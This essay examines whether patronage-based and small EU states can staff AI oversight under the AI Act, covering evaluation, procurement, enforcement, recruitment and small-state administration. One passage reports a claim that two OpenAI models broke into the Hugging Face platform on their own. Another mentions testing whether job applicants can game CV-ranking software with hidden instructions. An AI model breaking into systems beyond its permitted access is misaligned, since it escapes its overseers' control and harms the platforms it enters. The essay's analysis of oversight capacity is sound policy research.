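# Can Patronage-Based and Small-State Governments Build the Expertise to Oversee AI?

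## What oversight of AI asks of a government

Public authorities oversee artificial intelligence (AI) by testing AI systems, choosing which ones the state will use, and enforcing rules on the organisations that sell or run them. This work takes specialists, and governments differ in how they hire. Some fill public jobs by open competition, while others give a good share of them to party supporters, relatives and friends of friends. Countries also differ in size. Malta has roughly 600,000 inhabitants and Germany more than 80 million, but both must enforce the AI Act, the law on AI that the European Union (EU) adopted in 2024. Can a government that hires through connections, or a very small one, find and keep people who can do this work?

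There are reasonable arguments both that these governments can build the expertise to oversee AI and that they can't. A minister who owes jobs to supporters has little reason to hire an outsider with a doctorate in statistics, and a country of half a million people may not have such a person. But the same minister may fear a public failure more than a disappointed supporter, and so protect one technical office from the party while the rest of the administration carries on as before. Political scientists call such an office a pocket of effectiveness, meaning a public body that performs well inside a state that mostly does not. A small state also has fewer companies and ministries to oversee.

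A sceptic can also reject the question on the ground that AI specialists are scarce everywhere, and there is good evidence that they are. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) puts base pay for senior technical staff at $52,000 to $109,000 a year in the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on the most versatile AI models. The range is $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, and $241,000 to $422,000 at the European offices of leading AI companies. The paper also describes slow recruitment, rigid employment rules and pressure to balance nationalities at the AI Office. The Commission is neither small nor known for patronage, yet it struggles to recruit. A vacancy in a national AI authority therefore does not by itself show that patronage or small size is the cause. To show that, one would have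 to find that patronage-based and small governments do worse than others that recruit from the same market.

### Patronage, politicisation and merit

*State capacity* is a government's ability to carry out its decisions. *Technical capacity* is the part of that ability that depends on specialist staff, tools and access to information. A government can have high state capacity overall but very little technical capacity. For example, its tax office may collect nearly all the tax due but employ nobody who can test a machine-learning model.

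*Patronage* means giving public jobs at political discretion, often to supporters or personal contacts. *Clientelism* means exchanging public benefits, including jobs, for political support. A party that gives a clerk's post to a family that brings in forty votes is doing both. A minister who makes an old university friend head of an agency is practicing patronage but not clientelism, because the friend's vote was never in doubt. If a mayor trades road repairs for votes, that is clientelism without patronage, since no one is given a job.

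*Politicisation* is choosing, promoting or removing officials on political grounds, whether or not this gives jobs to friends or wins votes. For example, a government politicises its civil service when it denies a good inspector a promotion because her last report embarrassed a minister.

*Merit recruitment* is hiring by open competition based on tested or documented ability. A *Weberian bureaucracy*, named after the German sociologist Max Weber, combines it with secure careers and impersonal rules. An agency that holds a fair examination but gives the winners one-year contracts, renewable at the minister's discretion, has merit recruitment without secure careers or impersonal rules.

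These terms describe how officials get, hold or lose their posts, not how competent they are. Merit recruitment selects for whatever its examinations test, so even an honest system will recruit lawyers if the examinations test law. A neutral official who won her post twenty years ago in an examination on administrative law may be unable to read a model's test results, while a party loyalist may have spent ten years building fraud-detection software.

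### One hiring tool, three jobs

Oversight covers three jobs that need different people: evaluating a model or system, procuring one, and regulating those who sell or use it. An interior ministry that receives 4,000 applications for sixty clerical posts might want software to read and rank the CVs. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software among the high-risk uses, on which the Act places strict duties because of where people use the systems, such as in hiring or policing. Often nobody can find out why a system reached its result, so, in the Commission's own example, it is hard to tell whether a job applicant has been unfairly disadvantaged. The example matters more in a patronage-based state, where the software would rank candidates for jobs that ministers are used to handing out.

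**Evaluation** should come before the ministry signs anything. An evaluator runs the tool on past applications and compares its ranking with the judgement of experienced recruiters. She checks whether a candidate can raise the score by hiding instructions in the file. To test for bias, she changes one detail of a CV at a time (a first name, a date of birth, a gap for parental leave) and checks whether the rank changes. Gardhouse and colleagues point to résumé-screening systems built on language models that put candidates at a disadvantage by gender and race. She has no official pass mark to rely on, because the European standard on accuracy, as they describe it, sets out metrics and methods but no threshold at which a system is good enough to sell. Her job takes statistics, machine learning, software security and a fair idea of what the clerks will do day to day.

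Evaluating the general-purpose model underneath such a tool takes far more work. METR, a private evaluation organisation, employs 30 people and focuses almost entirely on the risks of AI agents, which are systems that pursue long tasks with little supervision. Hardware also matters. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) notes that a government with substantial computing capacity can support independent testing directly, while one that depends on imported hardware and foreign cloud providers works under different constraints. An interior ministry has no reason to attempt any of this for a tool used by sixty clerks.

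**Procurement** turns the evaluation into contract terms. Under the European Commission's *Article 43* text, the seller of a hiring tool checks its own product against the Act's requirements without an outside certifier, though some biometric systems need one. The ministry therefore relies on the seller's assessment unless it can test the tool itself or secure a contractual right to do so.

Once the tool is running, the ministry becomes a *deployer*, the Act's term for an organisation that uses a system, and the European Commission's *Article 26* text sets out its duties. It must assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the system. If it has reason to think that the tool presents a risk, it must suspend its use and inform the seller and the authorities.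 A public body may not use the tool if it finds that the system is missing from the EU's database. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that these duties are thin because the Act requires a seller to design measures for human oversight but does not clearly oblige the deployer to put them into practice. If they are right, oversight depends heavily on the ministry's own competence. The ministry needs contract lawyers, budget staff, an engineer who can read technical documentation critically, and personnel managers willing to overrule a ranking. It still needs them after the purchase, because someone has to notice when the tool gets worse and decide when to retire it.

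**Regulation** might begin with a rejected job applicant complaining about CV-ranking software to the *market surveillance authority*, the national body that checks AI systems on the market and can order corrections or fines. Its officials first have to establish that the software is high-risk. This is easy for CV-ranking software but harder for many other uses of AI. In a study of 106 uses that Gardhouse and colleagues cite, researchers could not conclusively classify nearly 40 per cent. The European Commission's *Article 74* text then entitles the officials to the seller's documentation and the data used to train, validate and test the system. They can also get the source code, but only if they need it to assess whether the system meets the requirements, and only after they have exhausted tests and audits based on the documents and data or found them insufficient.

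An authority gains little from the right to see a training set if it has nobody who can analyse it. It also needs investigators, people who know equality and data protection law, and someone who can defend a fine in court. Prabhakar and colleagues likewise say that a state needs officials, lawyers, auditors and domain specialists, as well as engineers, to govern AI.

In this example the regulator is investigating a ministry, so an official whose promotion depends on the government may have to tell a minister's department to switch off its software. A regulator with able staff can still avoid acting against a ministry, so politicisation deserves attention even where patronage has not lowered the quality of the staff.

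### Who enforces what

The Act leaves most AI systems to national authorities, while the AI Office oversees general-purpose models, which can be used for many tasks. In *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, Marcelin (2026) describes this as a hybrid model. According to researchers, the national part still dominates, and there is a risk of uneven enforcement across the EU.

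The EU AI Act requires each member state to have at least one market surveillance authority and at least one *notifying authority*, which approves and monitors the organisations that certify AI systems. In practice, more bodies are often involved. Financial supervisors normally oversee AI in banking, and product-safety bodies oversee AI in the products they already monitor. The Act assigns police and border uses to the data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions.

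In July 2026 the EU's lawmakers moved the line between national capitals and Brussels. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), who supervises the seller of the ministry's hiring tool depends on who made the model inside it:

- If a software house trains its own model for ranking CVs and nothing else, the national authority supervises it.
- If a start-up builds the tool on another company's general-purpose model, the national authority supervises the tool and the AI Office supervises the model.
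- If the company that made the general-purpose model sells the hiring tool too, or a sister company in the same group does, the AI Office supervises both.

National authorities still supervise the ministry itself in all of these cases. The AI Office also takes over supervision of AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities continue to supervise several sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure, policing and the courts, even when one company makes both the model and the system.

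Central supervision reduces the work of national authorities, but they still need to be able to recognise a violation. An authority that suspects a seller supervised by the AI Office can ask the Office to act, but it must set out the facts, the relevant provisions and well-founded reasons for its suspicion. The Office then has four months to reply that it will act or explain why it will not. National officials must also help with inspections on their territory.

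The AI Office has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Legal powers do not guarantee access to information. In the same report, Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complains that the EU learned from a company blog post that two OpenAI models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own.

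### The staffing duty and the timetable

Paragraph 3 of the European Commission's *Article 70* text requires member states to give their national authorities adequate technical, financial and human resources, and "a sufficient number of personnel permanently available". Together, these staff must have an in-depth understanding of AI, data processing, cybersecurity, privacy and other fundamental rights, and the ways a system can endanger health or safety. They must also know the applicable technical standards and law.

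The rule specifies no number of staff and makes no adjustment for population, so Malta needs the same range of knowledge as Germany. One person may cover several fields, and a state may put all the tasks in a single authority, so three or four versatile officials could perhaps satisfy the wording. They might not be able to handle two serious investigations at once, however. The words "permanently available" are also hard to reconcile with a plan to rely on consultants hired for individual projects.

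The rule also does not prescribe how a state should recruit. Article 70 requires authorities to be independent, impartial and expert, but a minister who appoints a qualified friend does not break any of these requirements. The checks are mild. Each government reviews its own needs once a year, and every two years it reports to the Commission on its resources and whether it considers them adequate. The Commission passes the reports to a board of member-state representatives, which may make recommendations.

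Zenner (2024), in *The AI Act*, counted 88 national-level responsibilities in the original law, 55 of them categories of enforcement activity. Some of the 88 are optional and the 2026 amendments have changed others, but a small state starts with much the same list as a large one.

Most of the demanding work is still to come. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Parliament and the Council postponed them to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Their main reasons were that technical standards and guidance were late and that the national authorities were too, so slow administrations helped delay the rules for everyone. Marcelin found that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, the Commission's list of national contact points covered eight of the 27 member states.

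The ministry with its 4,000 applications may have even longer. If its hiring tool was on the EU market before 2 December 2027 and the design does not change significantly, the seller and the ministry have until 2 August 2030 to comply. National authorities already have work to do, because the Act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025. But a government that lacks specialists has until December 2027 to find them before the high-risk rules begin to apply, and longer before the older, unchanged systems in its own ministries must comply.

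### Four kinds of government

Patronage and small size are separate obstacles to expert staffing, and a government can have either without the other. With an upper limit of three million inhabitants, seven EU members count as small states: Malta, Luxembourg, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Slovenia and Lithuania. Ireland, with over five million people, is above that limit and makes a useful comparison. Grouping governments by size and by whether they hire through patronage gives four combinations, each with its own likely staffing obstacle.

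| | Mostly merit-based hiring | Mostly patronage-based hiring |
|---|---|---|
| **Larger state** | Qualified people exist and can compete for posts; private-sector pay may draw them away | Qualified people exist, but posts may go to someone else |
| **Small state** | Competition is open, but few may enter it, and one resignation can empty a unit | Few qualified people exist, and posts may go to someone else |

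Any of these expectations could turn out to be wrong. The grid is useful mainly for choosing comparisons. Comparing states of similar size can show what patronage does, and comparing states that hire in the same way can show what size does. If a small patronage-based state has no AI specialists, that case alone can't show whether patronage or size is responsible, and the main cause may be the pay gap that Brussels also faces.

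Population figures are enough to place a country in a row, but choosing its column is much harder. In a country where most professionals know each other, the best applicant may well be a former student of the person who chairs the selection panel, and an outsider can easily mistake that for patronage. Hiring can also vary within one state, so that a central bank recruits by examination while a ministry does not. Choosing the column therefore requires evidence about who got the posts and by what procedure. Scores for whole countries are a start, but they can miss a well-run regulator in a badly run state.

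## Why patronage might keep experts out, and why it might not

Under patronage, a minister is free to give a technical post to an expert, so anyone who thinks patronage keeps experts out has to explain how.

### The people a party can reach

A party that hires through its contacts can hire only people whom someone in the party knows. Suppose 20 people in a country can test a CV-ranking tool for bias, and the party has an independent 10% chance of knowing each of them. On average it will know two, and the chance that it knows none is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If the country has only five such people, the party will know 0.5 of them on average, and the chance that it knows none rises to 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

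The gap widens if the authority needs a small team.

| | 20 qualified people | 5 qualified people |
|---|---|---|
| Average number reached | 2 | 0.5 |
| Chance of reaching nobody | 0.12 | 0.59 |
| Chance of reaching three or more | 0.32 | 0.01 |

The 0.1 represents patronage, as the chance that the party's network reaches any given expert. It is the same in both countries, so the difference between the columns comes from size alone. If the smaller country's government advertised the posts instead, and the notice reached each expert with probability 0.5, it would miss all five with probability 0.03. The 0.1 is an invented figure, and the true one may be higher in a small country, where more professionals know somebody in the party. If it were 0.34, the smaller country would be as likely to find nobody as the larger one is at 0.1.

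The calculation also assumes that the party's chance of reaching one expert is independent of whether it reaches another. This is probably false, because specialists study and work together. Suppose the 20 experts work in four laboratories of five, and the party has a 0.1 chance of having a friend in each laboratory. If it has a friend there, it reaches all five experts; otherwise, it reaches none of them. The party still reaches two experts on average, but the chance of reaching nobody rises from 0.12 to 0.66. If the smaller country's five experts share one laboratory, the chance of reaching nobody there rises from 0.59 to 0.9.

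Dependence can also help, because a party whose contacts are spread so that it always knows exactly two of the 20 will always find someone. But in the smaller country, even the best-spread network fails at least half the time. The party has a 0.1 chance of knowing each of five people, so its chance of knowing at least one of them is at most 0.5.

All this matters only if the party fills the technical posts itself. *Party patronage in contemporary democracies* (Kopecký, Meyer Sahling and colleagues, 2016), which surveyed 947 experts on 22 countries, found that patronage is most common in senior posts and reaches the middle and lower ranks mainly in countries where it is extensive. In other countries, a party may choose the head of an AI authority while the engineers get their jobs through ordinary competition.

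### Careers that depend on a patron

Hiring a capable official achieves less if her next promotion depends on the minister whose software she is testing. Dahlström and Lapuente argue in *Organizing Leviathan* that politicians and officials keep each other honest when their careers are separate, because each group has its own interests and watches the other. Officials judge whether careers are separate by who gets hired. If jobs go to party loyalists, officials conclude that the party controls promotion, even if the law says otherwise.

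Their main example is a network of companies that Francisco Correa, a Spanish travel agent, built and that won contracts from administrations run by the Popular Party. The companies split their bills to stay below €12,000, the level at which a public tender became compulsory. In July 2006 Correa's employees went round eight departments of the Madrid regional government asking for payment, and took notes. Several officials noticed the split bills at once. Some said they had to speak to their bosses, some sent the visitors to another department, and one stopped answering the phone. None of them told an auditor, a prosecutor or a newspaper, although many of the officials visited had tenure. Ana Garrido, a municipal employee who did expose the network, ended up selling handmade bracelets for a living.

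These officials knew enough to spot the fraud but had no reason to act on it. An evaluator who finds that a ministry's hiring tool marks down women could be in the same position. Papaioannou (2018) argues similarly in *Essays on Contemporary Patronage, Public Administration, and Reform* that an official hired on merit owes nobody a favour and can more easily refuse to hide unfavourable government statistics.

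Dahlström and Lapuente chose the Spanish cases to illustrate their theory, so the cases show how the mechanism works but not how common it is. They also doubt the usual remedies, because merit recruitment is not correlated with heavy regulation of the civil service in their comparison of countries, and they expect people to get around outside watchdogs. If they are right, the AI Act's requirement that national authorities be independent will do little where everyone knows the party decides who gets the next job.

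### Elections, and people who never apply

Patronage jobs often end with the patron's term. Grindle's *Constructing, Deconstructing, and Reconstructing Career Civil Service Systems in Latin America* (2010) reports that up to 30,000 posts change hands in Mexico when a new administration takes over. In the Dominican Republic, about 3,000 members of the career service lost their jobs after the government changed in 2004. Rich countries have done the same. Under the old spoils system, incoming American presidents would dismiss more than ten thousand officials from the Post Office alone, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Personnel Is Policy* (2025).

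This does more damage the longer the job takes to learn. A new postal clerk may need a few weeks, but an AI evaluator also has to learn which sellers' documents have proved unreliable, why the office chose a certain test, and what it told the last company that objected. Papaioannou notes that this knowledge can be lost when staff leave, and that outgoing appointees may sabotage their successors. Under the AI Act, older high-risk systems in ministries need not comply before August 2030, so an official hired now to prepare for them will probably face a general election, and possible replacement, first.

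Some experts may not apply at all. Applying takes time, which an expert with a good job may not think worth spending. Suppose she would win one honest competition in four but believes that the party has settled half of all competitions in advance. She would then put her chances at one in eight, and may well stay where she is. If enough experts do the same, the minister can truthfully report that no suitable outsider applied, and then appoint a friend. To an observer, the country seems to have no experts. Even after the party stops fixing competitions, the first honest one can attract few outsiders because experts still believe the result is settled. This is hard to study because there is no record of the people who never applied.

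### The case for discretion

Defenders of political appointments start by pointing out that the alternative can work badly. Grindle argues in *Jobs for the Boys* that patronage has lasted because it gives political leaders the flexibility to pursue many aims, including hiring good people quickly. Her 2010 paper describes reform-minded presidents and ministers in Latin America who used their appointment powers to bring in skilled professionals within a short time. When Mexico introduced a career service for middle and senior posts in 2003, filling a post could take months, and about 30 per cent of posts were vacant in the first years.

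Pay is the other attraction. Chilean governments used to give senior officials envelopes of cash to attract well-qualified people, until a minister admitted it in 2002 and the scandal led to a reform. The envelopes were a bad solution to a real problem. The AI Office has the same problem because companies in Europe offer several times its salaries.

Examinations can also miss capable people. One argument, set out in a VoxEU column, is that politicians with some discretion can pick candidates whose competence and motivation are hard to measure with a formal test. This argument has some force for AI if the examination tests only law.

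These are good reasons to let an agency hire quickly, pay more and set its own tests, but weaker reasons to let a minister choose the staff. A law could give the agency all three freedoms and have a panel of specialists choose the staff. The case for patronage is stronger where parliament will not pass such a law or the finance ministry will not pay for it.

A minister may also want competence for his own purposes. Kopecký and colleagues asked their experts why parties appoint people. The motive was control of policy and institutions in 43 per cent of answers, and both control and rewarding supporters in another 41 per cent. Reward alone was rare. A party that wants its policy to work needs appointees who can carry it out, while someone appointed only as a reward needs no skill. When asked what parties look for in appointees, 84 per cent of the experts mentioned professional background, 70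 per cent political allegiance and 62 per cent personal connections (they could name several).

The same survey also limits the defence. In countries where patronage reaches further into the state, appointees tend to be less professional (a correlation of −0.54). Some respondents who answered "control" meant control over what the media report, or the chance to build corrupt networks. The survey covered none of the seven small EU member states. Iceland, the only country in it with fewer than three million people, had a medium amount of patronage, and professional background was still the leading criterion there.

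*The Issue of Patronage in Latin America* (Panizza, Peters and Ramos Larraburu, 2023) classifies patronage appointees by whether the patron's trust in them is partisan and whether the patron wants professional or political skills. Through patronage, one government can appoint both an activist whose real work is the party's campaign and an economist whom the finance minister has trusted for years. The paper calls appointees like the economist *programmatic technocrats*, and some of them stay on to work for governments of other parties. An AI authority staffed by programmatic technocrats might be very good, but patronage doesn't guarantee that the next minister will know any.

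Toral (2023), in *How Patronage Delivers*, goes further, arguing from research in Brazilian municipalities that a political connection can make an official *work* better. Politicians can more easily monitor, reward and punish officials they are connected to than strangers. Connected officials can call someone in power to get resources, and they share the politician's priorities and have the politician's trust. Toral adds that the same ties make the bureaucracy more useful to a corrupt politician.

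In AI oversight, the value of such trust depends on the task, so Toral's argument is more persuasive for evaluation and procurement than for regulation. A minister who would ignore a stranger's advice to cancel a bad purchase may take it from an appointee he trusts. But an official at the authority who shares that minister's priorities, and whom he can fire, is badly placed to investigate his department.

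Grindle does not think patronage inevitably produces incompetence. Its fatal weakness, in her view, is that it is capricious, because the results depend on what the people in charge want. Overseeing AI requires competent staff for many years, under several ministers, so this weakness may matter more here than in a reform that one determined president can finish in a single term.

### Pockets of effectiveness

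Some government offices stay competent for a long time in states where most do not. In an extract from a book on African states, Hickey and Pruce quote a comparison in which the gap in corruption scores between Ghana's best-rated and worst-rated agencies is about as large as that between Belgium and Mozambique.

McDonnell (2020), in *Patchwork Leviathan*, argues that such offices arise when able and committed officials are concentrated in one place. Many weak states have some of these officials but scatter them, and so get little from them. Ten good analysts spread over ten ministries each work among colleagues with different habits. In one unit, they can check each other's work, train newcomers and discourage the hiring of relatives. On this reasoning, a country with six AI specialists should keep them together rather than divide them among six market surveillance authorities, and the AI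 Act allows it to give most of the work to one authority.

The unit's managers also need some freedom. *Bureaucrats at Work* (DeMattee 2021) summarises McDonnell's theory that they must be able to recruit the people they want, cultivate impartial and effective habits in the team, and protect it from outside interference. Patrons have similar discretion over appointments, but the difference is who holds it and what that person wants from the appointee.

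McDonnell studied four units in Ghana: the commercial courts, a policy unit in the finance ministry, a department of the central bank, and the broadband monitoring unit of the telecommunications regulator. Many of their staff had a first degree from a leading Ghanaian university, which gave them standing and contacts at home, and an advanced degree from abroad. McDonnell picked these units because they were successful. Choosing cases this way can make a common trait look like a cause of success, so McDonnell compared each unit with a similar one in the same parent organisation. DeMattee still wonders whether the theory holds only for work that requires technical expertise, but AI oversight is such work, so this limit would not exclude it.

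Good managers cannot protect a team alone. *The politics of state capacity and development in Africa* (Hickey, 2019), a research review, finds that rulers protect an agency when they need what it produces. In Ghana, successive governments of different parties have protected the Cocoa Board because cocoa earns foreign currency. Protection is also more likely under a strong leader who faces little risk, early or midway through a term, and harder to sustain when parties compete fiercely for power. Several Brazilian agencies did well under Getúlio Vargas's authoritarian government, then declined after civilian rule and multi-party politics returned. Hickey regards this apparent fit with authoritarian rule as a problem. Hickey and Pruce, drawing on five African countries, put more weight on factional fighting among elites, especially where institutions are too weak to regulate it.

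An AI authority meets these conditions poorly. When Hickey's project asked experts in Ghana, Rwanda, Uganda and Zambia which public bodies performed best, they mainly named finance ministries, central banks and revenue authorities. A government notices within months if its tax office stops working, but it may not notice before the next election if its AI authority never opens an investigation. Some of its ministries will welcome the lack of scrutiny. Still, the Ghanaian broadband unit suggests that a technical regulator can become a pocket of effectiveness.

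Foreign support can partly make up for a lack of interest at home. Hickey and Pruce call it essential to the agencies they studied, and it may have mattered for Greece's tax authority. The AI Act provides less of this support than a lender would, because its checks on national resources are mild.

### Form without function

Outside pressure can also lead a government to copy the visible parts of a good regulator, such as its statute, board and published strategy, without the staff or habits that make it work. The development scholars Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock call this *isomorphic mimicry*. The imitation succeeds because an outsider can read a law in an afternoon but may need a year to find out how an office performs. It can also leave a country worse off than before, because people who ask for a real regulator will be told they already have one.

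All 18 Latin American countries in a 2006 Inter-American Development Bank study, cited by Grindle, had a career civil service in their constitutions and in law. Yet in the early 2000s only Brazil, Chile and Costa Rica recruited significant numbers of officials through one. In Ecuador, only 300 of the 12,000 people who joined the government in 1983 had taken the required examination. Politicians got around these laws, usually without having to repeal them, by suspending recruitment competitions, cutting the budget of the body that ran them, or hiring people on temporary contracts that the law did not cover. By 2002 Argentina had almost 17,000 temporary appointees working alongside its official career service.

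A working agency can also lose its powers and funding. Brazil set up a powerful department in the late 1930s to run entrance examinations and modernise the administration. After Vargas fell in 1945, governments took away most of its powers. An attempt to abolish it in 1947 failed, but its share of the national budget fell from 2.2 per cent in 1945 to 0.3 per cent in 1962.

EU membership does not prevent this. Sotiropoulos (2004), in *Democratization, Administrative Reform and the State in Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain*, describes a lasting gap in Greece between formal adaptation to EU rules and what officials did in practice. Under the AI Act, a government could name an authority, appoint a director and send someone to meetings in Brussels without employing anyone who could analyse a training set.

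However, an authority that exists only on paper may have been created in good faith. Every new authority exists in law before it has staff, and some build up their staff slowly. Grindle finds that decades of half-implemented reforms left all four countries she studied with somewhat more stable and professional administrations, though often in ways the reformers had not planned.

### Evidence that would separate the theories

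Researchers could test whether patronage keeps experts out by comparing people hired through discretionary appointment with people hired through open competition for the same kind of post. If patronage blocks expertise, the discretionary hires should be less qualified in both technical and clerical posts. If politicians want competence where they need it, the gap should be large among clerks and small or absent among data scientists.

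Elections provide another comparison. If turnover is the problem, specialists should leave after a change of government, and the number of tests and investigations should fall and stay low until their successors have learned the job. If Grindle's account of quick hiring holds, equally qualified replacements should arrive within months. In a real pocket of effectiveness, most of the specialists should stay, though the departure of the minister or director who protected it would be a harder test.

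A government may get few expert applicants because patronage deters them or because the country has too few experts. To find out which, one could look at who applies when the government makes a competition credibly open, for instance by letting foreign specialists choose the winner. If patronage had been deterring qualified people at home, they should start to apply, perhaps after a few rounds. If the country has too few of them, applications will hardly change, and the government will need a different remedy because fairer competition doesn't address the shortage.

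The career theory concerns what officials do once in post. It predicts that a regulator whose staff depend on the government will act readily against private companies but seldom against ministries, even when the complaints are equally serious, and that better training will not change this. If inexperience were the real cause, enforcement should be weak against both, and training should improve it.

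Extra money can help show whether an authority has only copied the form of a working regulator. If an authority is willing and free to do its work but lacks resources, a larger budget should lead within a year or two to more technical tests, more requests for sellers' data and, where needed, more corrective orders. An authority that is only a copy may add offices and posts, but it will still test almost no systems.

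## What small size does to a public administration

A small country's government can struggle to staff an AI authority even if it hires entirely on merit, because part of the work is the same whatever the country's size.

### A team of twenty

Suppose an authority needs at least 20 specialists to cover the knowledge that the AI Act requires. The figure is invented, and a state whose regulators share staff might need fewer. But whatever the minimum is, it is a larger share of a small state's population than of a large one's.

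| Country | Population (millions, approximate) | Specialists per million people in a team of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Malta | 0.57 | 35 |
| Luxembourg | 0.68 | 29 |
| Estonia | 1.4 | 14 |
| Lithuania | 2.9 | 6.9 |
| Ireland | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| Germany | 83.5 | 0.24 |

Germany would have to employ about 2,900 specialists to match Malta's rate, whereas Malta could match Germany's by employing one person for seven weeks a year.

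Malta would find it harder to recruit the team than to pay for it. At €70,000 a post, a team of 20 costs €1.4 million a year, or about €2.50 per resident. But if one person in 10,000 could do the work, Malta would have 57 such people, and the authority would need 35 per cent of them. Germany would have 8,350 and would need 0.24 per cent of them for a team of the same size.

This comparison exaggerates the gap, because Germany has more companies and complaints and would need more than the minimum staff. If each country adds two officials per million inhabitants to handle cases, Malta needs 21 people and Germany 187, and Malta's rate per million falls from nearly 150 times Germany's to about 17 times. The burden of being small therefore depends on how much of the work is fixed, such as reading the documentation for a hiring tool, and how much grows with population, such as handling complaints.

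### Several jobs for one official

*Small States and Bureaucracy* (Randma-Liiv, 2002), a research review, explains that small states need most of the kinds of specialist that large states need, but fewer of each. A government can respond by dropping an activity, doing less of it, or giving one official several tasks. One study in the review found that small civil services are less likely to have separate specialists for planning, inspection and guidance. Officials usually still do this work, but alongside other duties. That is awkward for AI oversight because market surveillance is largely inspection.

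Farrugia (1993) wrote in *The special working environment of senior administrators in small states* that officials in small states do not "enjoy the luxury of concentrating on one responsibility". The same is true of ministers. *The Core Executive and Small States*, by Corbett, Veenendaal and Connell, draws on 112 interviews from six small states and mentions a Samoan minister responsible for commerce, public enterprises, housing, accident compensation, sports facilities and an airline.

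An official with several jobs tends to favour the work she trained for. For example, a lawyer who runs both AI enforcement and data protection may read every contract without ever testing the software.

In a small public administration, one person may hold jobs that conflict. A Surinamese politician complained to researchers that some members of parliament work as advisers in ministries whose budgets they are supposed to scrutinise. A small state's only machine-learning engineer could face the same conflict if she advised the interior ministry on buying a CV-ranking tool and later inspected that tool for the market surveillance authority.

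A small state could hire a separate expert for each task, but it may have only a few weeks' work a year for a specialist in, say, biometric systems. Randma-Liiv suggests that part-time posts would let small states employ real experts in place of one "universal professional", but warns of conflicts of interest. A part-time AI expert's other employer might well be a company that sells AI.

### Posts that depend on one person

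Large administrations usually define a post and then look for someone to fill it. Small ones, according to Randma-Liiv, often create a post because a talented person happens to be available, and redraw the organisation chart when that person leaves. If the post is new and specialised, nobody else may know enough to write the job description, so the specialist decides what the job is. In a country with only one or two people in the field, nobody nearby can tell whether the specialist does the job well, and some specialists have got away with poor work. An AI evaluator in this position could produce years of test results that no colleague can check.

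Officials who settle matters in conversation may also leave their successors little written record of what they decided and why.

A rough calculation shows how fragile such an office is. Suppose five officials each cover one field that the AI Act requires, and each has a 15 per cent chance of leaving in a given year. The authority then has a 56 per cent chance of losing its only expert in at least one field that year. If two officials cover each field, the chance of losing both experts in at least one field falls to 11 per cent, but the authority needs ten people. The calculation assumes that officials leave independently of each other, so a second official provides less protection if a company might hire both at once.

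### Few promotions, and reasons to leave

A field with only two or three specialists is too small for a career ladder. Many officials in small administrations reach their highest post early and then stay there, which Randma-Liiv counts among the causes of brain drain. Promoting a specialist into general management would advance her career but waste her training. Some governments therefore create senior posts, occasionally with no subordinates, for people they want to keep. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether such a post was created for a valued engineer or for a minister's friend.

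Corbett and colleagues report that officials also leave for international organisations. They quote the small-state scholar Baker, who warned in 1992 that "only a few brains need to be drained before a serious systemic crisis occurs". The obvious destinations for an AI specialist in a small EU state are technology companies and Brussels. The AI Office pays badly by industry standards but may pay well by national ones. It is also under pressure to balance nationalities, so it may be particularly keen to hire a Maltese or an Estonian.

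Samoa tries to keep its graduates by paying for them to study abroad and requiring them to work at home for a fixed period afterwards. *How does population size influence administrative performance?* (Jugl, Veenendaal and colleagues, 2024) describes the scheme and notes that graduates may be reluctant to stay on after that period under less educated managers. The shortage of graduates also encouraged the government to appoint qualified people regardless of sex, and women came to lead eight of 17 ministries and departments. A shortage can therefore lead a government to appoint people on merit, at least where it wants the work done.

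Even experts who stay in their jobs may often be away from the office, because small states have to attend many of the same international meetings as large ones. When one person in an office of five travels to Brussels, a fifth of the staff is gone.

### Inspecting people you know

People in small societies expect to meet the same neighbours, colleagues and relatives in many settings for the rest of their lives, so they learn to hide hostility, keep their opinions to themselves and avoid disputes. David Lowenthal, whose work Randma-Liiv summarises, called this *managed intimacy*. It leads managers to give weak staff overly kind appraisals.

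An AI inspector in a country with one university may have studied with the founder of the company she is inspecting. She may find it hard to recommend a fine if they are friends, and the company may doubt that a fine is fair if they fell out years ago. In *Informality in Small State Governments*, Jugl argues more generally that close relations can speed up an administration when they are friendly and block it when they are hostile.

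Pressure also comes from other ministers. A Maltese minister told Jugl and colleagues that when an authority plans to remove one or two parking spaces, the eight families on the road may call the minister they vote for, who then calls the minister in charge. A minister whose hiring tool is under investigation has more at stake, and so has more reason to intervene.

Officials know about these risks and sometimes guard against them. Research that Randma-Liiv cites found that ministries in small states often adopt very detailed rules for recruitment and promotion, and may follow them more rigidly than ministries in larger states do. Some governments also recruit abroad.

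### The case for being small

The same ties can make government faster. Jugl reports that officials in small states often say they simply phone the colleague or politician responsible. Corbett and colleagues found that coordination was not the main problem for governments in the six small states they studied, although much research on large states assumes that it is. Ministers there often know where individual government vehicles are and how a particular building project is going.

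This could help with AI, where a complaint about a hiring tool may concern the market surveillance authority, the data protection authority and an equality body. In a small state, the three directors may be able to agree in an afternoon who will do what. Randma-Liiv and Sarapuu (2025) argue more broadly, in *Small states as poster children of robust governance?*, that staff who can do several jobs, close networks among public leaders and high social trust help small states cope with turbulence.

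*When the framework doesn't fit* makes the most direct argument that a small government can be agile in governing AI. Its author, Tamsin Deasey-Weinstein, leads the AI work in the digital strategy of the Cayman Islands, a British territory with 89,000 people. Deasey-Weinstein writes that Cayman can gather every relevant decision-maker in one room and can pilot, test and revise an approach within months. Cayman plans to teach its financial regulator and its ombudsman to handle AI rather than create a separate AI regulator. The account is first-hand, but it describes no completed pilot and compares Cayman's speed with a larger country's only in general terms.

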